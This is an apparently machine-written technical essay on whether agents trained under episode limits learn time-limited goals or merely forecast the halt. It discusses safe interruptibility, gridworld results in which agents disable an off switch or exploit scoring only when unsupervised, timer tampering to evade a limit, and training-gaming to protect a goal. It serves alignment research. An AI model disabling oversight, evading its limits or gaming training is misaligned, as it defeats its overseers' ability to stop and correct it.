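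The theorems also state precisely what the data do determine, but those results carry over less well to trained networks. They assume that the observer knows how the agent's choices depend on its reward, and usually also how it expects the environment to respond. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* spells out the assumption that an agent's beliefs about what follows each action match the actual probabilities. How a trained network chooses and what it expects are part of the question. A goal-limited agent may have no belief about the halt at all, and a habitual agent may have no goal to infer. More kinds of agent therefore fit a training record than the theorems cover.

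The learning processes also differ. An algorithm for inferring rewards searches for a reward function that fits its data. Reinforcement learning makes small changes to the current policy without comparing candidate goals. Two training rewards that differ by potential shaping have the same best policies, but they give reward at different times, so they can produce different updates during training. Theorem 4.2 proves only that a badly wrong reward function exists among those that fit the data. It doesn't give the probability that training would produce such a goal.

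### Discounting and the risk of being stopped

The same ambiguity appears when a halt comes at a random time. Suppose an agent faces a hazard of 10%, meaning a one-in-ten chance at each step that something ends the episode. The agent doesn't discount, so it values a reward of 1 equally whenever it arrives. If the reward is five steps away, the probability that the agent is still running when it arrives is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the reward is worth about 0.59 to the agent now.

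Another agent faces no hazard but has a discount factor of 0.9. It multiplies the same reward by 0.9 five times and also arrives at 0.59. For a whole stream of rewards and a hazard of h per step, the two calculations are:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[r_t] \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1-h)^t\, \mathbb{E}[r_t] \qquad \text{when } \gamma = 1-h$$

Both expectations are taken over a run that nothing interrupts. The agent on the left cares less about later rewards, while the agent on the right is less likely to be there to collect them. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that the equality holds for every policy, situation and action, so the two agents agree on the best plan and on how much worse each alternative is.

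If someone removes the hazard and the agents know it, the discounting agent still values the distant reward at 0.59, while the other agent now values it at 1.

In the file example, this could change what an agent does. If a hazard of 15% per step replaces the fixed limit, a run lasts 6.7 steps on average, and an agent that does plain work expects to process 6.7 files. An agent that builds the tool has a 38% chance of surviving the six steps needed to build it, after which it can expect to process 13.3 files, so it averages 5.0. An undiscounting agent that knows the hazard does plain work, and so does an agent with a discount factor of 0.85 that believes nothing will stop it. Without the hazard, in a run of 100 steps, the undiscounting agent builds the tool at once and the discounting agent still doesn't. With a hazard of 10% for the first agent, or a discount factor of 0.9 for the second,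 either would have built the tool from the start, since it then yields 10.6 files on average against 10 for plain work.

The equality holds only if the interruption does not depend on what the agent does, as Dewanto and Gallagher point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021). If agents could lower their chance of being interrupted, one that does not discount would have a reason to do so, while one that discounts and expects no interruption would not.

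An agent can also both discount future rewards and expect a hazard. Let d(t) be the weight its goal gives to a reward at step t, and S(t) the probability it assigns to still running then. The reward's value to the agent depends on the product d(t) × S(t). An agent that discounts by about 5% a step and expects a hazard of about 5% a step also values the reward five steps away at 0.59. If the hazard disappears, its valuation rises to 0.77, between those of the other two agents.

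The equivalence also holds for some hazards that an agent doesn't know exactly. Fedus and colleagues build on an earlier result that when an agent's uncertainty about the hazard has a particular form, its valuations match hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt). This way of valuing delay took the place of a prediction about risk in their test, a small world where an agent chooses one of several paths, with bigger rewards at the end of longer paths. They trained hyperbolic discounting agents without any hazard and compared the agents' estimates with the undiscounted value of each path under random hazards. The average squared error was 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best of the agents they show with a single ordinary discount factor.

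However, an uncertain agent learns from surviving. With k = 0.1, it initially values a reward five steps away at 0.67. After ten steps without an interruption, it has reason to think the hazard is low, and it values a reward another five steps away at 0.80. An agent that simply applies the hyperbolic formula to every delay would still value it at 0.67. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) handles this by letting values depend on elapsed time as well as on the situation. A goal and a forecast stay equivalent throughout an episode only if the goal's weights belong to particular steps, such as step 10, and not to delays counted from the present.

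### The fixed halt

An enforced limit of ten steps is the extreme case, where the hazard is zero until the end of step 10 and then 100%. Schultheis and colleagues work in continuous time and assume that the chance of survival falls smoothly, so a sudden halt lies outside their theorems. With separate steps, the value of a plan is still a simple sum:

$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d(t)\, S(t)\, \mathbb{E}[r_t], \qquad S(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & t \le 10\\ 0 & t > 10 \end{cases}$$

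For a forecast-limited agent, d(t) is 1 at every step and S(t) removes every term after step 10. For a goal-limited agent, d(t) is zero after step 10, so the sum stays the same even if the agent expects to run forever.

A fixed halt constrains what the agent values less than a constant hazard does. With a hazard of 10%, about 35% of episodes would reach an eleventh step if the agent never finished early. Its actions there affect its score, so an agent that lost all interest in files after step 10 could lose reward. With a fixed halt, S(11) is zero, so d(11) can be anything: 0 for an agent that is indifferent to the eleventh file, 1 for an agent that wants it as much as the first, or 1,000 for an agent that has been working towards it all along. If all three know the halt is coming, they process the same ten files and get the same score.

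## When reward or the learning rule does separate the two

The equal-reward argument assumes that nothing an agent does in its ten steps can lead to anything it values after the halt. But the halt stops only the agent. A program it started may keep running, and a message it sent may still reach someone. If producing such effects lowers reward, a goal-limited agent and a forecast-limited agent no longer earn the same amount.

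### Effects that outlast the halt

Suppose an agent in the file example can spend one step scheduling a job on another machine, which will process five files after the halt. The score still counts only the files finished by step 10. As before, a forecast-limited agent that counts files regardless of who processes them schedules the job, because it expects 14 files instead of 10, and it scores 9. The goal-limited agent doesn't schedule the job and scores 10.

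A gap of one point is enough, because the size of the gap cancels out of DeepSeek-AI's formula when a group contains only two different scores. If half the episodes include the job, those episodes get an advantage of −1, the same as episodes with the tool did, although the tool lowered the score by two points.

Reward favours the agent that values the limit only if producing the later effect lowers reward and the effect arrives after scoring. If scheduling the job took no step, both agents would score 10. If the designers waited for the job to finish and counted its files, the forecast-limited agent would score 14 and the other 10. Scoring later only moves the boundary, though. Carlsmith notes that a model trained on month-long episodes still loses reward if it sacrifices results within the month for something further off.

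Losing reward doesn't necessarily turn a forecast-limited agent into a goal-limited one. The updates make scheduling rarer, and they could do this by making the agent stop valuing files finished after step 10. But the agent could also come to value only the files it processes itself, expect scheduled jobs to fail, or ignore the scheduler out of habit, and it would score 10 in all four cases.

### Offering the trade on purpose

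The maths model that spends its five minutes writing a letter asking the world to solve the problem later loses reward for the same reason as the agent that schedules the job. Carlsmith considers this the most salient reason to doubt that models will form goals that extend beyond the episode. Training doesn't select for such goals, and it penalizes them whenever they lead a model to sacrifice reward. The sacrifice can be much less conspicuous than a letter, since any effort a model spends on outcomes that can't affect its score could have gone toward the score.

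Carlsmith suggests creating these trade-offs deliberately. This is a form of adversarial training, in which designers construct situations likely to bring out an unwanted behaviour and then train against it. For example, if a model has learned to want gold coins over all time, designers can offer it the chance to give up coins in the current episode for more coins later, and train it against accepting. Carlsmith sees this as a reason for optimism as long as the model doesn't yet understand that it is in training. He leaves open whether the situations would be varied enough, and whether training would put enough pressure on a model that earns only slightly less than the maximum reward.

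Once a model understands its training, it might decline the offer to protect its goal, which would be training-gaming. Suppose the file agent expects to work on one run of 100 steps after training. With its present goal, it would build the tool and finish 188 files. If training had made it goal-limited, it would finish 100, which is 88 fewer. Scheduling the job would gain it four files now. If it thinks scheduling the job adds more than a 4-in-88 chance (about 5%) of losing its goal, declining serves that goal better. It then scores 10, and the offer no longer distinguishes it from a goal-limited agent.

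Only an agent that considers what later versions of the network will do after the halt, and knows how its present choices affect them, can make this calculation. Carlsmith adds that a model might understand its training without gaming it, and then the offer could still make a difference.

### Opportunities and gaps

Training can separate the agents through after-effects only if the agent believes it can cause some. When a model answers maths questions in training, often only the program that checks the answer reads its text, so a letter in that text reaches nobody. A model that knows this has no reason to write one, and its attitude to later outcomes never affects its score. A model that wrongly expects the letter to arrive still loses reward by writing it, and the halt prevents it from finding out that it was wrong. An agent with network access has more real opportunities to cause after-effects.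 Even when the environment is fully reset after each episode, each update changes how the network will act later, and a training-gaming agent tries to control that change.

An agent may also overlook an opportunity. If it doesn't know that scheduled jobs survive the halt, it just processes ten files. Even if it does know, training can only update against choices that appear in the sampled episodes. If the agent schedules the job once in 10,000 episodes, that choice appears in about one of every 625 groups of 16 episodes.

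The equal-reward argument also assumes that the agent can't evade the halt. Suppose it can use its first step to tamper with the timer and make the run last 20 steps. As with the extension that took a step, only the forecast-limited agent has a reason to do this, and it finishes 26 files, 6 of them by step 10. If the score counts all 26, it beats the other agent's 10, and training favours the agent that gets round its limit. If the score counts only files finished by step 10, it loses by 6 to 10.

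Designers could exploit this by letting some episodes continue after scoring. Suppose half continue to step 20, unscored, and the agent can't tell in advance which. The forecast-limited agent then expects 18 files on average if it builds the tool and 15 if it doesn't, so it builds the tool and scores 8 at step 10. The goal-limited agent doesn't build it and scores 10. The two agents earn different rewards because the environment no longer enforces the limit in every episode.

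### Limits that vary

Now suppose the limit is 10 steps in half of the episodes and 20 in the rest. The designers announce the limit at the start of each episode and always enforce it. An agent that always does plain work averages 15 files, one that always builds the tool averages 18, and one that builds it only in the 20-step episodes averages 19. Reward therefore favours an agent that keeps track of the limit over one whose goal always ends at step 10, and over one that expects a halt at step 10 whatever the announcement.

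An agent that cares about the files it finishes within whatever budget it has still performs the same as a forecast-limited agent that believes the announcement. Both finish 10 files in a short run and 28 in a long one. Adding more limits wouldn't separate them, since both would build the tool whenever the limit exceeded 12 steps. The announcement affects what the first agent values and what the second predicts. A habitual agent can also match them if it has learned to build the tool on reading "20", although its routine would have to become more elaborate to handle many different limits.

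In an experiment by Pardo and colleagues, a car sits in a queue, nine slots from an exit, and earns a point only if it gets there. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% risk of a collision that ends the episode. An agent given the remaining time learned to adjust its overtaking to the time and distance left. Agents without that information learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position. The first agent had clearly learned to use the deadline, but it would overtake in the same way whether it valued reaching the exit before the deadline or valued reaching it at any time and knew the run would end.

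### A time-out as an end or as an interruption

Two agents with equal scores stay tied only if the learning rule responds to the score. Some rules respond to something else. Pardo and colleagues' two ways of handling a time-out, as the end of all value or as an interruption, differ in one term of the target y towards which the algorithm corrects its estimate. With r for the last reward and s′ for the situation at the time-out, the targets are:

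$$y_{\text{end}} = r \qquad\qquad y_{\text{interruption}} = r + \gamma\, \hat v(s')$$

In the file example, suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the value estimate ignores the step count, so whatever the algorithm learns about having the tool at step 9 also applies at step 11. If the algorithm treats the time-out as an interruption, the value of having the tool satisfies v = 2 + 0.99v, which gives 200. Plain work forever is worth 100. Building the tool first is worth 0.99⁶ × 200, or about 188, so the agent learns to build it. But no episode contains more than four steps of work with the tool, so the agent scores 8 in every episode when plain work would have scored 10. The learning rule doesn't correct this because it uses the estimate of what would have come after the time-out.

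Pardo and colleagues showed such a split in a small grid world. Reaching one corner earned 50 points, reaching another earned 20, and each move deducted a point. Episodes lasted three steps. One agent could see the time and treated the time-out as the end. It went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed where it was. Another agent learned from the same kind of episodes but treated the time-out as an interruption, and it always headed for the 50-point corner. In another task, agents trained for 50 steps at a time to push a cube onto a series of targets. When run for 1,000 steps, the version that treated the time-out as an interruption reached far more targets.

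Treating the time-out as the end of all value favours neither the goal-limited nor the forecast-limited agent. Treating it as an interruption disfavours both, because they do plain work while the estimates favour the tool. The forecast-limited agent's goal already covers later files, so it could adapt by dropping its forecast of the halt, whereas the goal-limited agent would have to acquire a different goal. The interruption rule therefore gives some reason to expect unlimited goals, but the agent it produces isn't forecast-limited either, since it acts as if the run would continue.

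### Learning rules that ignore an override

Someone can also interrupt an agent by overriding the actions its policy selects. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, wanted agents that learn neither to avoid nor to seek such interruptions. They describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. If the robot learns from the rewards it actually gets, carrying is worth at most 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay inside, although its designers consider carrying more important.

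Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s, and its estimates settle where they satisfy:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The term on the right uses the best next action, whatever the agent does next, so the estimate doesn't change if an operator overrides the agent's next action. A related method, Sarsa, uses the next action that actually occurs, so its estimates include the overrides. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in their sense and that Sarsa isn't, though a small change fixes this.

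Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this to any rule for changing an agent's actions, including rules that inspect its policy. They show that a policy that maximizes reward directly is optimal for the environment with the changes included (Proposition 1), while a policy that satisfies the equation above is optimal for the environment without them (Proposition 2). Q-learning reaches the second kind of policy if it never stops trying every action in every situation (Theorem 6).

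Their experiments fit the theory. In one, an agent can do a task in simulation or in reality, and it can either complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring for an extra point. If its policy would exploit the flaw in simulation, a supervisor aborts the real run and the agent loses 3 points. The agent trained with Q-learning chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw in both places, so the supervisor kept aborting its runs and it averaged close to −3. The agent trained with an evolution strategy, which tries variants of a policy and selects among them only by total reward, learned to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Each method gave the same result in all 100 training runs.

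Two further tests came from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small environments for studying unsafe behaviour. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. Q-learning left the switch alone, while the evolution strategy disabled it. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions become random. The evolution strategy avoided the whisky, but Q-learning drank it, because a method that ignores overrides also ignores damage to its own control.

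To apply this to a deadline, suppose a file run lasts 20 steps, but after the tenth step the designers override each action with 90% probability, making the agent idle instead. Plain work then yields 11 files on average, 10 before the overrides begin and 1 after. Building the tool first yields an average of 10, so an agent trained to maximise reward directly learns to do plain work. A Q-learning agent values both plans as if there were no overrides, at 28 files for building the tool and 20 for plain work, so it builds the tool.

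If the probability reaches 100%, the guarantee fails. The agent never processes a file at step 11, so Q-learning never updates its initial estimate of what doing so is worth. Because interrupting with certainty can prevent learning from converging, Orseau and Armstrong's proof also keeps the probability below 1 and lets it approach 1 only in the limit. They exclude interruptions that an agent can predict, such as one at 2 a.m. every night. An agent should prepare for those, and they think this may need a completely different solution.

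An enforced limit can also fall outside the theory. If the designers treat the halt as a move to a final state with no further reward, it is part of the environment, and Q-learning takes it into account like any other consequence. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can sometimes choose whether to describe a limit this way.

### Credit that crosses the reset

Some learning rules can favour effects beyond the episode even though each episode's score ends at the halt. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its past self. In Carlsmith's simplified account, the agent can take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Training counts only the current day's reward, so we would expect the agent to take the point.

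Simple policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly from the scores, learned to take the point. Q-learning sometimes learned to give, because it averages the rewards that followed each choice, and these averages can be misleading. An agent that gives for a long stretch receives 10 points nearly every day, so giving appears to be worth about 10. During a long stretch of taking, it gets only its own point each day, so taking appears to be worth about 1.

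Population-based training can have a similar effect. It runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. A learner that gave up points earlier may be ahead when the learners are compared. Krueger and colleagues were able to prevent this by rotating the learners through different copies of the environment, so that none benefited from the points it had given up, but the rotation didn't work well in a simulated news recommender.

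In the file example, these methods could favour building tools for later episodes if tools survived the reset. A goal-limited agent has no reason to build them.

### Policy gradients on language models

Language-model training mostly uses policy-gradient methods. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a learned value function to help judge actions, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the group-average method that DeepSeek-AI used. The paper points out that any method that stops a run early must specify how the unfinished run enters the learning signal.

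Basic GRPO does not estimate what would have followed a halt. An answer that runs out of tokens gets whatever score the checking program gives it, and nothing after the halt counts towards the update. The updates favour whatever scores best within the limit, much as direct reward maximisation does, so they still do not distinguish goal-limited agents from forecast-limited ones.

PPO can go either way. Pardo and colleagues used it for their hopping robot, both with and without value after the time-out. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance Seed, applies the interruption approach to a language model. Generation pauses after 8,000 tokens, the policy learns from the unfinished answer, and the model resumes it in the next training step, up to a maximum of 24,000 tokens. At the pause, the method assumes that one more token would have left the estimated value V unchanged.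 There is no reward at that point and no discounting, a setting that *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes as common practice for language models. The last token's contribution to the advantage is therefore:

$$\delta = 0 + V - V = 0$$

The pause doesn't affect the answer's score. This training does not favor finishing within 8,000 tokens, but it still favors finishing within 24,000, because an answer without a correct result scores zero.

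Like the DAPO team, the Skywork team tried leaving unfinished answers out of the update. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training with an 8,000-token limit that at first cut off about 40% of answers. These answers scored zero and so got negative advantages, which the team thought might bias training. When the team used one method of excluding them, accuracy on the answers that finished kept rising. Exclusion removes the penalty for running over the limit, but training can still reinforce only answers that fit within it. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is itself likely to introduce a bias.

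The results about overrides don't apply straightforwardly to policy gradients. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy gradients among the methods that aren't safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, on a choice between three options worth 1, 0 and −1, in which the environment favoured whichever options the policy made unlikely. The evolution strategy learned to prefer the worst option and averaged 0.55. Q-learning averaged −0.46 and REINFORCE −0.54, so REINFORCE neither ignored the changes, as Q-learning did, nor maximised reward. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

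An ordinary halt doesn't raise this difficulty, because the model selected every token before it and there are no tokens after it to learn from. The difficulty would arise if the training code inserted a token, such as a marker that ends the model's reasoning, and then treated that token as the model's own choice.

Designers can also build a forecast of the halt into a policy-gradient method. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) considers an outside observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, who becomes more likely to end the run as bad behaviour accumulates. Its method trains separate networks to predict the hidden costs behind the observer's decisions. The policy receives the predicted total as an input, and the algorithm discounts future reward according to the predicted chance of termination. The reward has no term for the limit,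 so designers could inspect or change the forecast of the halt separately.

This comes close to building a forecast-limited agent on purpose, but it doesn't guarantee one. The policy still learns from discounted rewards, and a discount for risk affects its updates the same way as a discount for impatience. So it could learn to prefer early rewards for their own sake, and might keep doing so after someone set the predicted risk to zero.

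## Whether the simpler solution has a limit in its goal

When neither reward nor the learning rule favours one of two solutions, inductive bias decides between them. The bias researchers discuss most is a preference for simple solutions. It seems to favour the forecast-limited agent, because "process files" is a shorter goal than "process files by step 10".

Carlsmith gives an argument of this kind for expecting goals that reach beyond the episode. He argues that goals don't have time limits by default, and that making a model indifferent to everything after a certain point takes extra work, which developers may not know how to do. If the goal is to finish files, a file finished at step 11 is the same kind of outcome as one finished at step 10. To value only files finished in the first ten steps, a network has to represent the boundary, keep track of the time, and stop counting files finished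 after step 10.

Carlsmith thinks that the mismatch between a model's own units of time and calendar time makes such goals even more likely. This argument is weaker for an enforced limit of ten steps or 32,768 tokens, because the environment and the network can use the same unit.

### What each agent has to know

Comparing only the two goals ignores the information needed to predict the halt. The forecast-limited agent has the shorter goal, but it refrains from building the tool only because it predicts the halt. The goal-limited agent can do without that prediction. Each agent therefore has to store information about step 10 in one place, the first in its forecast and the second in its goal.

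An agent that cares only about spending the current step on a file has a goal about as short as the unlimited one, needs no forecast, and scores 10. This works because the ten-step task never rewards investing steps in later results. Under an enforced limit of 20 steps, the same agent would finish 20 files while one that plans ahead would finish 28, so training would favor the agent that plans ahead. The argument that limits add complexity therefore applies best to tasks in which an agent must work towards later results.

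In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) compares whole networks by adding up the complexity of their world model, planning procedure, and goal. He is discussing models that behave well in training only to protect their goals. He assumes that any model capable of doing well needs the same world model and planner, so only the goals differ in complexity. Applying that assumption to a deadline would mean assuming the answer to which solution is simpler, because every agent's world model would then include the forecast of the halt.

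### A toy count in bits

The numbers here are invented for illustration. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify the goal of processing files, 12 to add a clause that ends the goal at step 10, and 12 to specify a forecast of the halt. An agent that already has the forecast can point to it in its goal, with a phrase such as "files finished before that", instead of spelling out the deadline again. The pointer takes 3 bits. Everything else in the networks takes the same number of bits.

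| Agent | Goal | Limit in the goal | Forecast of the halt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-limited, no forecast | 20 | 12 | 0 | 32 |
| Forecast-limited | 20 | 0 | 12 | 32 |
| Goal-limited, with a separate forecast | 20 | 12 | 12 | 44 |
| Goal-limited, with a pointer to the forecast | 20 | 3 | 12 | 35 |

The forecast-limited agent's goal is 12 bits shorter than the goal-limited agent's, but each agent's whole network takes 32 bits. If the limit clause took 10 bits instead of 12, the goal-limited agent would be simpler, at 30 bits.

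The tie ends if the agent also needs the forecast for another purpose, for example if its task includes telling a user how much work it will get done before it stops. Every agent must then include the forecast, and a limit in the goal can only add bits. The forecast-limited agent still takes 32 bits, and the simplest goal-limited agent takes 35. Whether trained agents have such a forecast is a separate question.

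The pointer has a large effect on the odds. If each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a given network, a 12-bit difference favours the forecast-limited agent by 4,096 to 1, but a 3-bit difference by only 8 to 1.

Carlsmith doubts that pointers differ much in size. He asks why it should take more parameters to point to a complicated concept than to a simple one, once a network has learned both. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, including its weights. If a network had 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits would be enough to identify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a pointer would use 50 parameters, or about one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion parameters.

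Whether such a small saving matters depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith gives two possible reasons. A simpler goal may free parameters for other uses and so raise reward, or the learning process may favour simple solutions even when reward is equal. Freeing twelve parameters would hardly change a large network's reward, so the case for either agent depends mostly on the second reason.

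### Evidence that networks favour simple functions

Hubinger illustrates the bias with a network trained to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Either colour or shape alone is enough to separate the training examples perfectly. When the colours are swapped, the network always classifies by colour, but one could only have guessed beforehand that colour would be the "simpler" rule.

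Earlier research tried to measure simplicity independently. Carlsmith describes experiments on untrained networks with random weights that turn a string of binary inputs into a single binary output. These networks were more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones. A function counted as simple if it had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, which roughly means that a compression program can greatly shorten the list of its outputs by reusing repeated patterns. Hubinger cites related work that compared ordinary training with drawing random weights until some happened to fit the data. Both methods reached particular solutions with similar probabilities, so much of the bias toward simple functions may be present before training starts.

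*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reviews findings that two-layer networks tend to depend on only a few combinations of their inputs. Deep transformers, the networks behind language models, typically learn patterns involving few inputs before patterns involving many. Larger networks are often biased toward simple functions too, although they can express more complicated ones.

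Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a link to the length of computer programs. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights a little at every update. Musat asks how small the weights can be if a network is to compute a given function f, and proves that:

$$\min_{\theta}\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p}\;\sim\;\frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

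The left side measures the total size of the weights θ, where δ is the spacing between the values a weight can take. K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of the shortest program that computes f. The symbol ~ means the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

The theorem covers networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store their weights at fixed precision. It describes the network with the smallest possible weights, which training may never reach. Musat's preliminary analysis suggests that drawing weights at random from the usual distributions would not favour short programs in the same way. Belrose, who was researching the bias, wrote in a forum comment that she "would be shocked" if the bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Musat's theorem connects the smallest weights to Kolmogorov complexity, but does not establish whether the connection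 holds for ordinary training.

Even if training reached the smallest weights, the theorem couldn't rank the two file-processing agents. For a function whose shortest program has a million bits, the right side is about 50,172. Adding 12 bits to the program raises that value by about 0.6. The theorem is about a ratio in the limit, so it can't resolve a difference that small.

K(f) also measures the complexity of the whole function, meaning everything the network would do in response to any input, including a message that the run has been extended. Two networks that would act alike in every situation have the same K(f), even if one has the limit in its goal and the other in its forecast. Musat cites recent results that relate the weights of other kinds of network to the size of a logic circuit or a logical formula. These sizes also measure the complexity of a function from inputs to outputs,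 not the complexity of a goal inside an agent.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) examines the common explanation that neural networks do well on new data because they prefer simple solutions. Classical learning theory has theorems showing that if a learning method chooses from a sufficiently restricted class of models, its error on the training data is probably close to its error on new data. Newer explanations define simplicity as a property of the individual model, such as small weights, but no theorem connects that property to success on new data. The success of neural networks is therefore weaker evidence for a simplicity bias than it appears.

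The classical theorems wouldn't settle the file example either, because they assume that the training data and the new data come from the same distribution. A run that continues past step 10 breaks that assumption.

Carlsmith adds a reason to treat goals and forecasts differently. Learning methods that favour simplicity may work well because patterns in the world tend to be simple. A forecast can match one of these patterns, such as the halt after step 10, but there is no true goal in the world for a network's goal to match. This explanation therefore gives less reason to expect simple goals than simple forecasts.

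### Simple in which language?

The toy count assumed a language in which goals have no limit unless a clause adds one. A different language could have the opposite default, so that "process files" means files in the current run. Describing the same two agents in that language would take 20 bits for the goal-limited agent and 44 for the forecast-limited agent, which would need 12 extra bits to extend its goal beyond the run and another 12 for the forecast.

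People who use Kolmogorov complexity often answer that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. Any general-purpose programming language can run a translator for any other, so switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, the translator's length. Carlsmith says it isn't clear to him when such constants matter. They clearly could in the file example, where the differences are 3 to 12 bits and a translator would usually be longer.

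Discounting gives another example. In the standard formula for return, a discount factor γ already has a place. An agent that expects an endless run prefers plain work to building the tool whenever

$$2\gamma^6 < 1, \quad\text{that is, } \gamma < 0.89$$

because the tool doubles its output only after a six-step delay. If γ can be anything between 0 and 1, about 89% of the possible values give the right behaviour, so it takes only a fraction of a bit to specify a suitable one. Such an agent would score 10 without a forecast and without knowing that step 10 is special. It isn't goal-limited, since it still gives some weight to step 11, but it shows how cheap impatience can be in a language that has a setting for it.

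Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters a network uses for an algorithm, which avoids translating the algorithm into an outside language. By that measure, how many parameters a limit adds depends on what the network has already learned. A language model has been trained on many sentences about deadlines and time allowed before it is trained as an agent. If its instructions also show the remaining budget at every turn, it may need little more than a pointer to make that budget part of its goal.

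Carlsmith's discussion of another puzzle supports this. If training chose the simplest long-term goal regardless of what the agent had already learned, an agent trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen. He finds that implausible, and suggests that things that matter during training may be easier to turn into goals. A limit present in every episode would be a good candidate for a goal, but so would the task itself.

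### Counting possible goals

Another argument is based on counting the goals that fit the training data. In the file example, an agent that correctly predicts the halt gets a score of 10 whether its goal ends at step 10, 11 or 12, or never ends. Only one of these goals ends at the limit, so training might seem likely to produce one of the others.

Carlsmith discusses a similar argument about scheming, where a model behaves well in training to gain power later. Very many long-term goals could motivate scheming, whereas a model that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. He gives little weight to the strict version of the argument, which infers the probability of these goals directly from their number. Knowing that a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one is little help in guessing where Bob ate if he prefers Mexican food. But Carlsmith accepts a "hazy" version,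 in which the variety of goals that could motivate scheming is a reason to take it seriously unless something is known to work against it.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject both versions. Their main example is a network trained on 992 addition problems out of the 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. Almost every function that answers those 992 correctly gets most of the rest wrong, so judging by the number of functions, we would expect the network not to learn to add. In practice, such networks learn to solve new problems.

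Networks can represent the bad solutions, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain why ordinary training avoids them either. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on new data. The resulting networks' weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training still reached 98.5% accuracy on new data in the case they show.

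Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely if nothing is known to favour any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) explains the difficulty with a classic puzzle about a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle depends on how the chord is chosen. Choosing its two endpoints at random gives 1/3, choosing its midpoint at random along a radius gives 1/2, and choosing its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle gives 1/4.

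With deadlines, too, the probability of the goal-limited agent depends on the prior. If "limited at step 10" and "unlimited" are equally likely, the probability is 1/2. If the goal is equally likely to end at any step from 10 to 100, it is 1/91. If each extra bit halves the odds and the clause stating the limit adds 12 bits, it is 1/4,097.

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, one reader replies that counting works if you count networks instead of functions. A short specification leaves spare bits, and every way of filling them gives another network that behaves the same. In the toy count, suppose each network has 35 bits. The forecast-limited agent uses 32, which leaves 3 spare bits and so 2³ = 8 versions. The goal-limited agent with a pointer uses all 35, so it has only one version. The ratio is 8 to 1, as before. Counting networks also needn't predict that they fail to add, because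 a rule for addition is short and many networks therefore implement it.

The reply saves the counting argument by adding a theory of what networks tend to learn. Another commenter asks what counting adds once simplicity determines the weights, and in the file example it adds nothing. The argument then faces all the earlier difficulties about the language used to measure simplicity and about how much complexity a forecast adds.

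Belrose and Pope's evidence is limited because the new addition problems were of the same kind as the training problems, and their answers follow from the rule that produced the training data. By contrast, nothing in the ten-step episodes determines whether a file finished at step 11 has value. A network could generalise perfectly to new files within ten steps and still have either goal.

Carlsmith points out that even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, training could overcome those odds in 100 steps if each step halved the number of candidates. But reward can't select between two agents that score the same under an enforced limit.

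### Speed and routines

Simplicity refers to how little information a network's weights store. Hubinger contrasts it with speed, which refers to how little computation the network needs when it runs. A network may be able to work something out each time instead of storing it, which makes the network simpler but slower. For example, if a language model's input includes "step 4 of 10", the model can infer when it will be halted from what it already knows about such messages. Predicting the limit this way adds few bits to the weights but takes some computation at every turn.

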